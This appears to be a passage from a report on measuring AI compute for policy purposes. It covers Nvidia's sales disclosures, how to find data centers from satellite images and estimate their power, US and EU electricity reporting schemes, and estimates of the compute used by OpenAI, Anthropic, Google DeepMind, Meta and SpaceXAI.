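Epoch AI calculates the "Other" category by subtracting the named owners' chips from total sales, not by counting chips directly, so a mistake about any one owner, such as the Oracle error, also changes "Other". An official should not treat a change of three or four percentage points as strong evidence that ownership has shifted.

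The share may have fallen in 2026. Nvidia now splits its data center revenue between two groups of customers. For the quarter to October, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion from "Hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Revenue from the second group nearly tripled in a year, while total data center revenue roughly doubled. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, calculates that the second group provided 44% of data center revenue, slightly less than in the previous quarter.

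These growth rates imply that "Hyperscale" customers provided about 69% of data center revenue a year earlier. That is well above the 50% to 60% in Nvidia's statements about its five largest customers, so the new category probably includes other companies. As with the earlier change of wording, the old and new percentages don't form a single series.

### What companies have to disclose

Securities law exists to protect investors, who mainly need to know whether a company is making money and what might stop it. A listed American company must report its revenue, capital spending and main business risks. It must also report when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it does not have to name the customer. It has no general duty to disclose how many chips it has sold or bought, where they are, or who rents them.

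Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) attributes 22% of the company's revenue to one direct customer and 14% to another. It does not name them, and they may not be the companies that will use the chips, because many direct customers are distributors or firms that assemble servers. Nvidia only estimates how much its indirect customers buy, using purchase orders and internal sales data.

The breakdown by country has the same problem, because Nvidia assigns revenue to where the direct customer is headquartered. It assigns $42.3 billion to Taiwan, but estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

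In the annual report, Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for "a meaningful amount of our revenue" by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The company is probably OpenAI, a frontier developer that describes itself in the same words. Investors can see that Nvidia's sales depend partly on a company that doesn't buy the chips itself, but Nvidia doesn't disclose how much revenue was involved, which cloud companies sold the services, or how many chips the developer used. Nvidia had a reason to mention the company, since losing its business would hurt sales, but no reason to go into detail.

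Nvidia must have had some figures to make this estimate, and a government can ask for them. According to the annual report, competition regulators in the European Union, the UK, the US, China and South Korea have already sent Nvidia broad requests for information about its GPU sales and how it allocates supply. The answers are not public, and an AI safety regulator or energy ministry in the same country may not be able to use them unless the law allows the competition authority to share them.

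Buyers' accounts contain less information about chips than sellers' accounts. Gerut (2026) reported in February that the major cloud companies' capital spending was approaching $700 billion a year. None of these companies regularly discloses how much of this goes to AI chips, and the share varies between companies. Oracle leases its data centers, so nearly all its capital spending is on equipment. A company that also pays for land and buildings might get far fewer chips for the same amount.

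Press reports of individual deals can be just as hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas. At the usual price of under $50,000 per chip, including networking, the chips would have cost about $20 billion. Epoch AI suspects that the $40 billion also covered a further expansion or equipment other than computers.

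CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI), is an exception. When it filed for a stock market listing in March 2025, it disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. In its quarterly results for 2025 it gave only the power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI used the earlier ratio of chips to power, adjusted for newer models, to estimate that CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e by the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the chips in operation should have earned $4.9 billion in rent, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

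### Small owners, private companies and leases

Subtracting the hyperscalers, Chinese companies, CoreWeave and xAI from the world total leaves about 17%, or 3.4 million H100e. That is about 17 times the capacity of Colossus in March 2025. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own most of the remainder. Other owners include research laboratories and companies that run their own machines, such as Tesla, which told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training.

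Some of these chips belong to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US promote to build national capacity. These projects provided about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Companies own most of them, so even a government that has sponsored one may have to ask the owner which chips it contains. Export officials would also want the most detail about the "Other" category, because smuggled chips seem to pass mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia.

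Private companies do not have to publish accounts for investors. xAI was private in 2025, so Epoch AI used the capacity of the company's two data centers in Memphis to estimate that it had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of the year.

Leases and joint ventures make it less clear what ownership means, so a tax authority and a safety regulator could reasonably assign the same chip to different companies. At Abilene, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Nvidia rents back some of the chips it has sold, for its own cloud service. Epoch AI uses an informal definition of ownership meant to capture control, and warns against using its figures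 as a guide to the companies' assets.

### The delay between sale and operation

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its direct customer, which is often a server assembler. The time between that delivery and the chips starting to run varies. CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips to work in early 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about five weeks by the end of the year. Leaving its chips idle would have been expensive, and other buyers may be slower.

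The delay affects comparisons between owners as well as the world total. Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft and Meta come mostly from sales, so they include chips that are not yet running. Its figure for xAI comes mostly from data centers already operating, so it leaves out most chips waiting for installation. A ranking of the three at a given date would put xAI too low.

The totals leave out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered. At the end of 2025 its inventory was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a quarter's sales. The totals also count any retired chips, because the datasets add up sales since 2022 without subtracting machines that owners have switched off. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, so some of the oldest chips in the count may already be out of use. The oldest chips are a small part of the total for now because sales have grown so fast.

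## Evidence from buildings, satellite images and electricity

Sales figures show roughly how many AI chips a company has bought, but not where it installed them or when it switched them on. Buildings are better evidence of both. To build a large AI data center, a company has to clear land, get permits and arrange a supply of electricity. The chips also give off so much heat that the cooling equipment is usually visible in satellite images. Researchers outside government have used these traces to estimate the size of individual sites. Energy agencies and grid operators could get more direct evidence by asking for it, but in the US most of their efforts to do so began only in 2026.

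### Finding a data center from above

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers. It usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or social media, then looks for it in satellite images. Sometimes it starts with only the name of a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the county until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there looked like a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

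A data center is easy to mistake for a warehouse or a factory from above, so the researchers look for a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They date the construction by comparing images from different months. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show a fan but frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and when the roofs went on. To see the cooling equipment, they buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. They sometimes also use thermal images from drones, which help show whether a site is running.

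Permits can reveal planned construction, which satellite images can't show. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application often names the owner and lists the planned buildings and the power of each generator. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total power roughly indicates the site's peak demand. This works less well for the largest AI data centers, where backup power can be much smaller than peak demand.

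Plans also change after a company has filed them. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Some local governments don't put permits online, so Epoch AI has much less information about data centers in those places until construction starts.

Monitoring is easier for a government on its own territory, where officials hold the permit files and can send an inspector. Abroad, it depends on images much as Epoch AI does, though it may have better satellites. It would also need trained analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but only for a private model that it sells.

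### From fans to megawatts

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The capacity of the cooling equipment therefore gives an estimate of a site's IT power, which is the power its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

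- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is normally the ratio of a site's total energy use over a year to that of its computing equipment. Peak PUE uses the maximum power of each instead, and is usually a little higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

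One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which provides a check:

- Cooling tower tons, at 3 gallons a minute each: 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160
- Heat removed, at 4,396 watts per ton: 48,160 × 4,396 = 212 megawatts

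The two results are within 1% of each other. This much cooling would support between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power, because the cooling overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, whose default value for Google is 1.2.

The method can produce large errors if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers. This gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

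### Coverage and error

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That is far more than the 10% to 20% that Pilz and colleagues covered by searching for announcements of supercomputers.

The database covers some kinds of data centers better than others. Most of its sites are in the US, and with some exceptions the researchers leave out data centers that opened before 2024. They are also more likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts, which attract less attention but could add up to a lot of compute.

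The database covered only 15% of the world's compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Coverage tripled in about a year, so the total in the database grew much faster than the world's compute did. Estimating a growth rate from these data requires following a fixed set of sites or correcting for sites the researchers discovered later.

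Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same figures, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI has not seen an error that large.

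Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI and Oracle site in Texas, allows a better test because it is unusually well documented. Its developer, Crusoe, published figures for its power and number of chips. Epoch AI has six figures for the site's power, some reported directly and others that it calculated from the cooling equipment and chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Even with this much evidence, the highest figure is 37% above the lowest. The error was larger when Epoch AI estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, partly from satellite images.

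The data center database and the chip ownership database are not fully independent. Epoch AI inferred xAI's chip holdings from xAI's buildings, so the two would match for xAI even if both were wrong. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates which chips are in a building.

### From megawatts to chips

Estimating compute from a building's power in megawatts requires an assumption about what equipment is inside. An H100 chip and its share of the surrounding server use about 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, for a total of 1,453 watts. The total for a chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system is 2,090 watts, but each of these chips counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents.

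| Contents of 100 MW of IT power | Watts per chip | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 1,453 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| GB200s | 2,090 | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Ordinary servers | – | 0 | 0 |

Press reports often give a data center's size in megawatts without making clear whether they mean IT power or total power. If the 100 megawatts includes cooling and the peak PUE is 1.4, only 71 megawatts is left for computing. That would support 49,000 H100s, or GB200s equal to about 86,000 H100e. A "100-megawatt AI data center" could therefore hold from 49,000 to 121,000 H100e, even if it contains only recent Nvidia chips.

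When a company hasn't disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site that opened in early 2026. This is sensible for a company that installs new chips promptly, but it would overestimate the compute in a building filled with older chips from elsewhere.

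A data center's compute can grow much faster than its power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and compute about 4.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. An energy ministry that tracked only the site's electricity would see a substantial expansion but could not tell how much compute had grown.

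The database also gives a cost for each site, currently $9 billion for Omaha. Epoch AI calculates these costs by multiplying IT power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt, so they cannot be used to check the power estimate.

### Berkeley Lab's national estimates

The best-known estimates of how much electricity American data centers use come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. It estimated that they used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The laboratory's latest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

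The researchers calculate these numbers from shipments of computing equipment, including expected future ones, rather than from electricity meters. They multiply the number of devices by the electricity each type uses in a year, then simulate the cooling for different kinds of data center in different places. The result is closely related to the chip-sales estimates in the previous section. If the shipment data left out a group of chips, the electricity estimate would leave them out too, so agreement between the two estimates would prove little.

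Smith and colleagues also changed their assumptions one at a time to see how much each affected the result for 2030:

| Scenario | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 649 | – |
| Fewer installations of IT equipment | 578 | −11% |
| Shorter working life for AI chips | 590 | −9% |
| More specialized graphics chips | 664 | +2% |
| AI servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 | +20% |

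The largest change comes from how servers run. Depending on this, the same stock of chips could use 649 or 782 terawatt-hours, so an estimate of the number of chips from national electricity use could be off by a fifth for this reason alone. The scenarios are not equally severe, so the small effect of extra graphics chips may only mean that the researchers tested a small increase.

The projection implies growth in electricity use of about 20% a year between 2023 and 2030, whereas the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. These rates are compatible because the electricity figure covers only one country, includes the ordinary servers that run websites, email and company databases, and doesn't reflect that newer chips do more work per watt.

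Another part of the Energy Department expects slower growth. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projects in *What's New* (2026) that data center servers will use 446 to 818 terawatt-hours in 2050, excluding cooling. Adding 40% for cooling and other overhead would raise the low end to only about 624 terawatt-hours, slightly less than Berkeley Lab expects all data centers to use two decades earlier. Better measurements of present use would give both offices the same starting point, though they would not settle the disagreement about 2050.

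### Asking the operators

The US has had no regular national survey of data centers' electricity use. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for compulsory, standardized reporting to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), whose powers to collect information date from the energy shortages of the 1970s. Senators argued in a letter published by Senator Warren's office that a 1974 law already allows EIA to demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption", and they asked the agency to make the answers public.

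On March 25, 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies of data centers, with web surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies operating in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, cooling, the building and its servers.

In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren two weeks later, EIA (2026) described the pilots as a necessary step toward a compulsory national survey. The agency wanted to find out which questions operators could answer well, and it planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by September 30. It also planned to ask about power that data centers generate on site, which a utility's meter may miss. Each company would get only some of the questions, to reduce its workload, and the answers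 could not count as official statistics.

EIA proposed the national survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the Federal Register notice for the new form, EIA-872. The survey would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power, enough for about 690 H100s. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend nearly nine hours on each filing. The survey would also have to cover any campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒.

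The notice does not state whether companies would have to respond, though EIA's April letter suggests that the agency wants a compulsory survey. The notice also contains no list of questions, so it is unclear whether EIA would ask about AI chips. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots as of late November.

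EIA would publish only aggregate results, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. The law generally bars an agency from using an individual company's answers for anything except statistics. This should make companies more willing to give accurate figures, but it also means that an export official or an AI safety regulator could not simply get a particular site's data from EIA.

The figures would also be somewhat old, because the 2027 survey would collect data for 2026. If AI compute kept tripling every year, the stock could be several times larger by the time the results came out.

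Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, half of EIA's threshold, to report every year. The reports go to a database that makes only aggregate figures public, and the first round was well short of complete even though reporting is compulsory.

A bill in the US Congress would require more disclosure about individual sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June. Operators of sites above 50 megawatts that house equipment for training or running AI would report their environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information. An operator whose report was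 six months late could face a penalty, though the bill does not set an amount.

Unlike EIA's proposal, the bill would single out AI sites, so even the list of sites required to report would be useful. But a company could still argue that its chip numbers were confidential. The House referred the bill to two committees and has not voted on it. A Senate version, S. 4727, has not become law either. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

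### Large-load registers

Grid operators need to know about a large data center years before it opens so that they can plan enough generation and transmission. A government could therefore learn about planned data centers from them, though their information may be secondhand. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and serves the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, does not take applications from large users itself. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that PJM relies on utilities to report the demand they expect. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their proposals, and PJM then had to judge how many of the projects were likely to go ahead.

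In July, the board of PJM (2026) told its staff to propose a registry of large loads, using data that local electricity distributors would have to supply. The registry would cover new customers of 50 megawatts or more (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*) and record each one's location, service area and any power supply of its own.

The registry was part of a contentious plan that would have let PJM cut power to some large users during shortages. The Energy Department took an interest in the tracking because, in its view, following a project until it enters service, shrinks or is canceled can help assign the cost of new power plants to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

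On October 9 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC appears to have kept the registry. Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, reported that a big change in how PJM tracks very large users was still coming, and 商傳媒 later reported that FERC had approved the 50-megawatt reporting rule.

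Two other measures would give federal agencies more information. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, has proposed standards for data centers of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. According to 商傳媒, Congress also passed a bill on December 1 that would require EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which utilities already use to report their electricity sales every year. EIA could then compare the utilities' figures with those from the operators.

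A 50-megawatt threshold is convenient for grid planning but rather high for monitoring AI. Meta's machine with 25,000 H100s, the leader in June 2024, would have needed about 44 megawatts, assuming 1,453 watts per chip and a peak PUE of 1.2. A register with that threshold could have missed it if it was the only large user on its site. A site just under the threshold could hold about 29,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the point at which some AI laws begin to apply, in about 100 days.

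The threshold matters less for newer sites, many of which need several hundred megawatts. A developer could still avoid the register by dividing its chips among smaller sites, but it would then have to train models over longer distances or use the sites for inference.

### Growth, owners and users in the electricity data

Power is good evidence of growth because a consistent error cancels out. If an analyst always overestimates IT power by 20%, the total is wrong in both years but the growth rate is right. A meter that includes cooling also gives the right growth rate, provided the PUE stays the same. Construction images and grid applications are also available early, so an energy ministry can see a large expansion coming before any chips arrive.

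To turn growth in power into growth in compute, the ministry needs one more number:

- Growth in AI compute = growth in AI power × growth in compute per watt

Suppose AI data centers in a region double their IT power while replacing H100s with GB200s. The newer chips provide about 1.76 times as much compute per watt, so total compute rises 3.5-fold. A government can estimate each chip's efficiency from public data sheets, but it also has to know how quickly owners are replacing the old chips. Official statistics also combine AI with other computing, so if AI's share of the electricity is rising, growth in total data center consumption will understate the growth in AI's power use.

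It also matters whether the figure measures capacity or consumption. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. A site that uses 526 gigawatt-hours in a year could be a 100-megawatt site running at 60% of capacity on average or a 60-megawatt site running at full capacity. An agency with both the peak demand from a grid register and the annual consumption from a survey could tell which it was and roughly estimate how heavily the machines were used.

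Electricity records are much weaker evidence of who owns the chips. A utility knows who pays the bill, but that may be a landlord, a cloud company or a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. The buildings at Abilene would draw the same power if Oracle sold all its chips there to another company.

The user is even harder to identify. Epoch AI notes that the general terms of deals between AI companies and cloud providers are public, but the arrangement for a given data center is often secret. Its entry for Omaha lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns both the chips and the laboratory. Some developers, including OpenAI, have disclosed their total power use, but these totals do not show which buildings used the power.

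Annual electricity figures also don't distinguish training from inference. A detailed record of a site's power use might help tell them apart, since thousands of chips in one training run tend to work and pause together, which makes power use swing. But operators can smooth out these swings with batteries or dummy calculations, and they have good reason to, because the swings strain the grid.

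## Estimates of how much compute each AI developer uses

Satellite images and electricity records can locate a building full of AI chips but rarely identify the company whose models run on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the chips they use are in other companies' buildings and accounts. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, but divide them among AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

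In September 2026, Epoch AI released Chip Users, a dataset that estimates the compute of five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX bought). The researchers would in principle include the leading Chinese laboratories, but so far they know the American industry better, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

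"Use" in this dataset means having chips available for research, training or inference. A developer that rents 100,000 chips and leaves 20,000 idle still counts as using 100,000.

It is less obvious how to count the chips that a cloud company uses to offer a developer's models to its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes them for Anthropic, which pays for the chips and books all the revenue. It excludes them for OpenAI, because Microsoft paid for the chips on which it ran OpenAI's models and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue. It estimates the effect of this choice at around 10% to 25% of a developer's total.

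### OpenAI's power figures

OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have published its power capacity over several years. The figures come from its chief financial officer. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, argued that OpenAI's revenue grows in step with its compute, which she put at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as capacity at the end of each year and converts the last one roughly as follows:

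- Published power: 1,900 megawatts
- IT power, after allowing for errors in the published figure: 1,950 megawatts
- Compute per megawatt: about 890 H100e
- Total: 1,950 × 890 = 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Rounding accounts for little of this range, because a figure rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW is off by at most 50 megawatts. The type of chip matters much more. If all 1,950 megawatts had powered H100s, OpenAI would have had about 1.34 million H100e, compared with about 2.36 million if it had used only the newer GB200s. OpenAI has not published its mix of chips, so the researchers assume that each year's new capacity matched what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. They also assume that OpenAI kept its older chips, because its rental contracts last several years.

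Friar also did not specify whether the gigawatts included cooling. If they did, OpenAI could have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading just a 10% chance because technology companies usually quote IT power, which excludes cooling. The lower bound of the published interval is therefore well above that figure.

### A check from cloud bills

Press reports of OpenAI's spending provide another way to estimate its compute. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are annual totals, but OpenAI was renting far more chips in December than in January, so the researchers first estimate the rate of spending at the end of the year. If spending grew steadily, that rate was about $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. They then divide the rate by the hourly price of renting a chip.

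| Method | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5-fold |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 3.2-fold |

The median estimates for 2025 based on spending and on power differ by only 6%. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because in May Epoch AI interpreted the gigawatt figures as IT power partly because doing so brought the two estimates closer together. Leaked accounts are also consistent with the reported compute bill. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors noted that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. But OpenAI had other suppliers, and the payments to Microsoft may have covered more than compute.

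For 2024, the estimate based on spending is about a third higher than the estimate of 384,000 H100e. If its spending grew steadily, OpenAI was spending about $10 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024. At that level of spending, 384,000 H100e works out to about $3 per H100e per hour. That was a typical price for an H100 in 2023, but by 2024 the price had fallen to just over $2. Long contracts signed in 2023 or a jump in spending after the new year could explain the difference.

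The two intervals for 2024 overlap, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but they imply different growth rates. The world's compute roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's grew much faster than that by the power method, but only slightly faster by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI published the power figures itself and the spending method needs more assumptions. That seems reasonable, but a government should treat the claim that OpenAI quadrupled its compute as less certain than the estimate of its compute at the end of 2025.

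### Anthropic and its rival's memo

Epoch AI had no published series of power figures for Anthropic. Its main evidence is a leaked memo to investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investment, so it had a reason to exaggerate its lead. Epoch AI therefore estimates a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The Trainium2 chips probably drew about half of the power and provide around 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, compared with 977 for the others. The average across all the chips is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimated total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

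The reported cloud bills suggest a lower figure for Anthropic, which spent $6.8 billion in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Both could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, since Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. The estimates imply that Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's compute for 42% of the money, so if both companies added capacity at similar times, Anthropic paid about 40% less per H100e.

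Estimates of the chips in individual data centers help decide between the two ratios. If Anthropic's compute had been only 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, held around 200,000. That would leave only 60,000 H100e for all the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic rented, which is implausibly low. The memo's figure fits these estimates better, although Epoch AI has overestimated Amazon's chips before.

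Anthropic's growth is harder to judge because the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate on power. Its compute seems to have risen 5.7-fold in a year, from an estimated 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Some of that apparent growth could come from the change of method, since the two methods gave estimates for OpenAI in 2024 that differed by a third.

Better spending figures became available in October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus to list its shares. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Earlier press reports, based on a leak, had put the planned amount at around $6 billion, which was fairly accurate. Analysts still need a price per chip-hour to estimate the number of chips from spending. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $5.6 billion a quarter would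 rent about 1.7 million H100e, and at $2 it would rent about 1.3 million.

The prospectus also confirms that Anthropic owns little of its compute. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By June 30 it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, as Global Data Center Hub reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic now plans what it calls its own data centers, but partners will provide and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute. Counting chips by owner will probably continue to miss most of the compute Anthropic uses.

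### Laboratories inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the researchers start with the parent company's chips and estimate how many the laboratory can use. For Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

- Chips that Google owned: 4.98 million H100e
- Chips already running, at 69%: 3.42 million
- Google DeepMind's part of those, at 46%: 1.58 million

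Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses 46% of Google's machine-learning compute. The estimate starts from a statement by Google's chief financial officer that about half of this compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI assigns Google DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, because businesses use the laboratory's Gemini models through Google Cloud, and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%. The 35% and 57% are largely guesswork, and the chief financial officer did not make clear whether "half" referred to power, money or computing speed.

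This split fits only loosely with the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If half went to the cloud business, only 10% would remain for the consumer version of Gemini and Google's advertising, search, maps and translation combined. Either the SemiAnalysis figure is too high or it measures something different from Google's "half".

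Meta has not published even a rough split of its compute between its AI laboratory and other uses. It owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.72 million were running. Many of those ran recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the AI laboratory gets about half, based on SemiAnalysis's models and analysts' passing remarks in a podcast. It describes its range for that share as "pretty rough".

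Meta had also begun to rent chips, signing a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue and reported only two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of it, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave no more than about $200 million that quarter, around a third of the contract's eventual quarterly rate.

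SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because nearly all of it was in two data centers that the company didn't share. SpaceX, publicly traded since June 2026, has published chip counts for both. The main uncertainty is whether part of the second site's latest expansion was running by December 31, 2025.

| Developer | End of 2025, median (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
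| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Buildings and company filings |

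Epoch AI's launch announcement gave a slightly lower median of 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The order of the top two is uncertain because their intervals overlap almost entirely. Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI.

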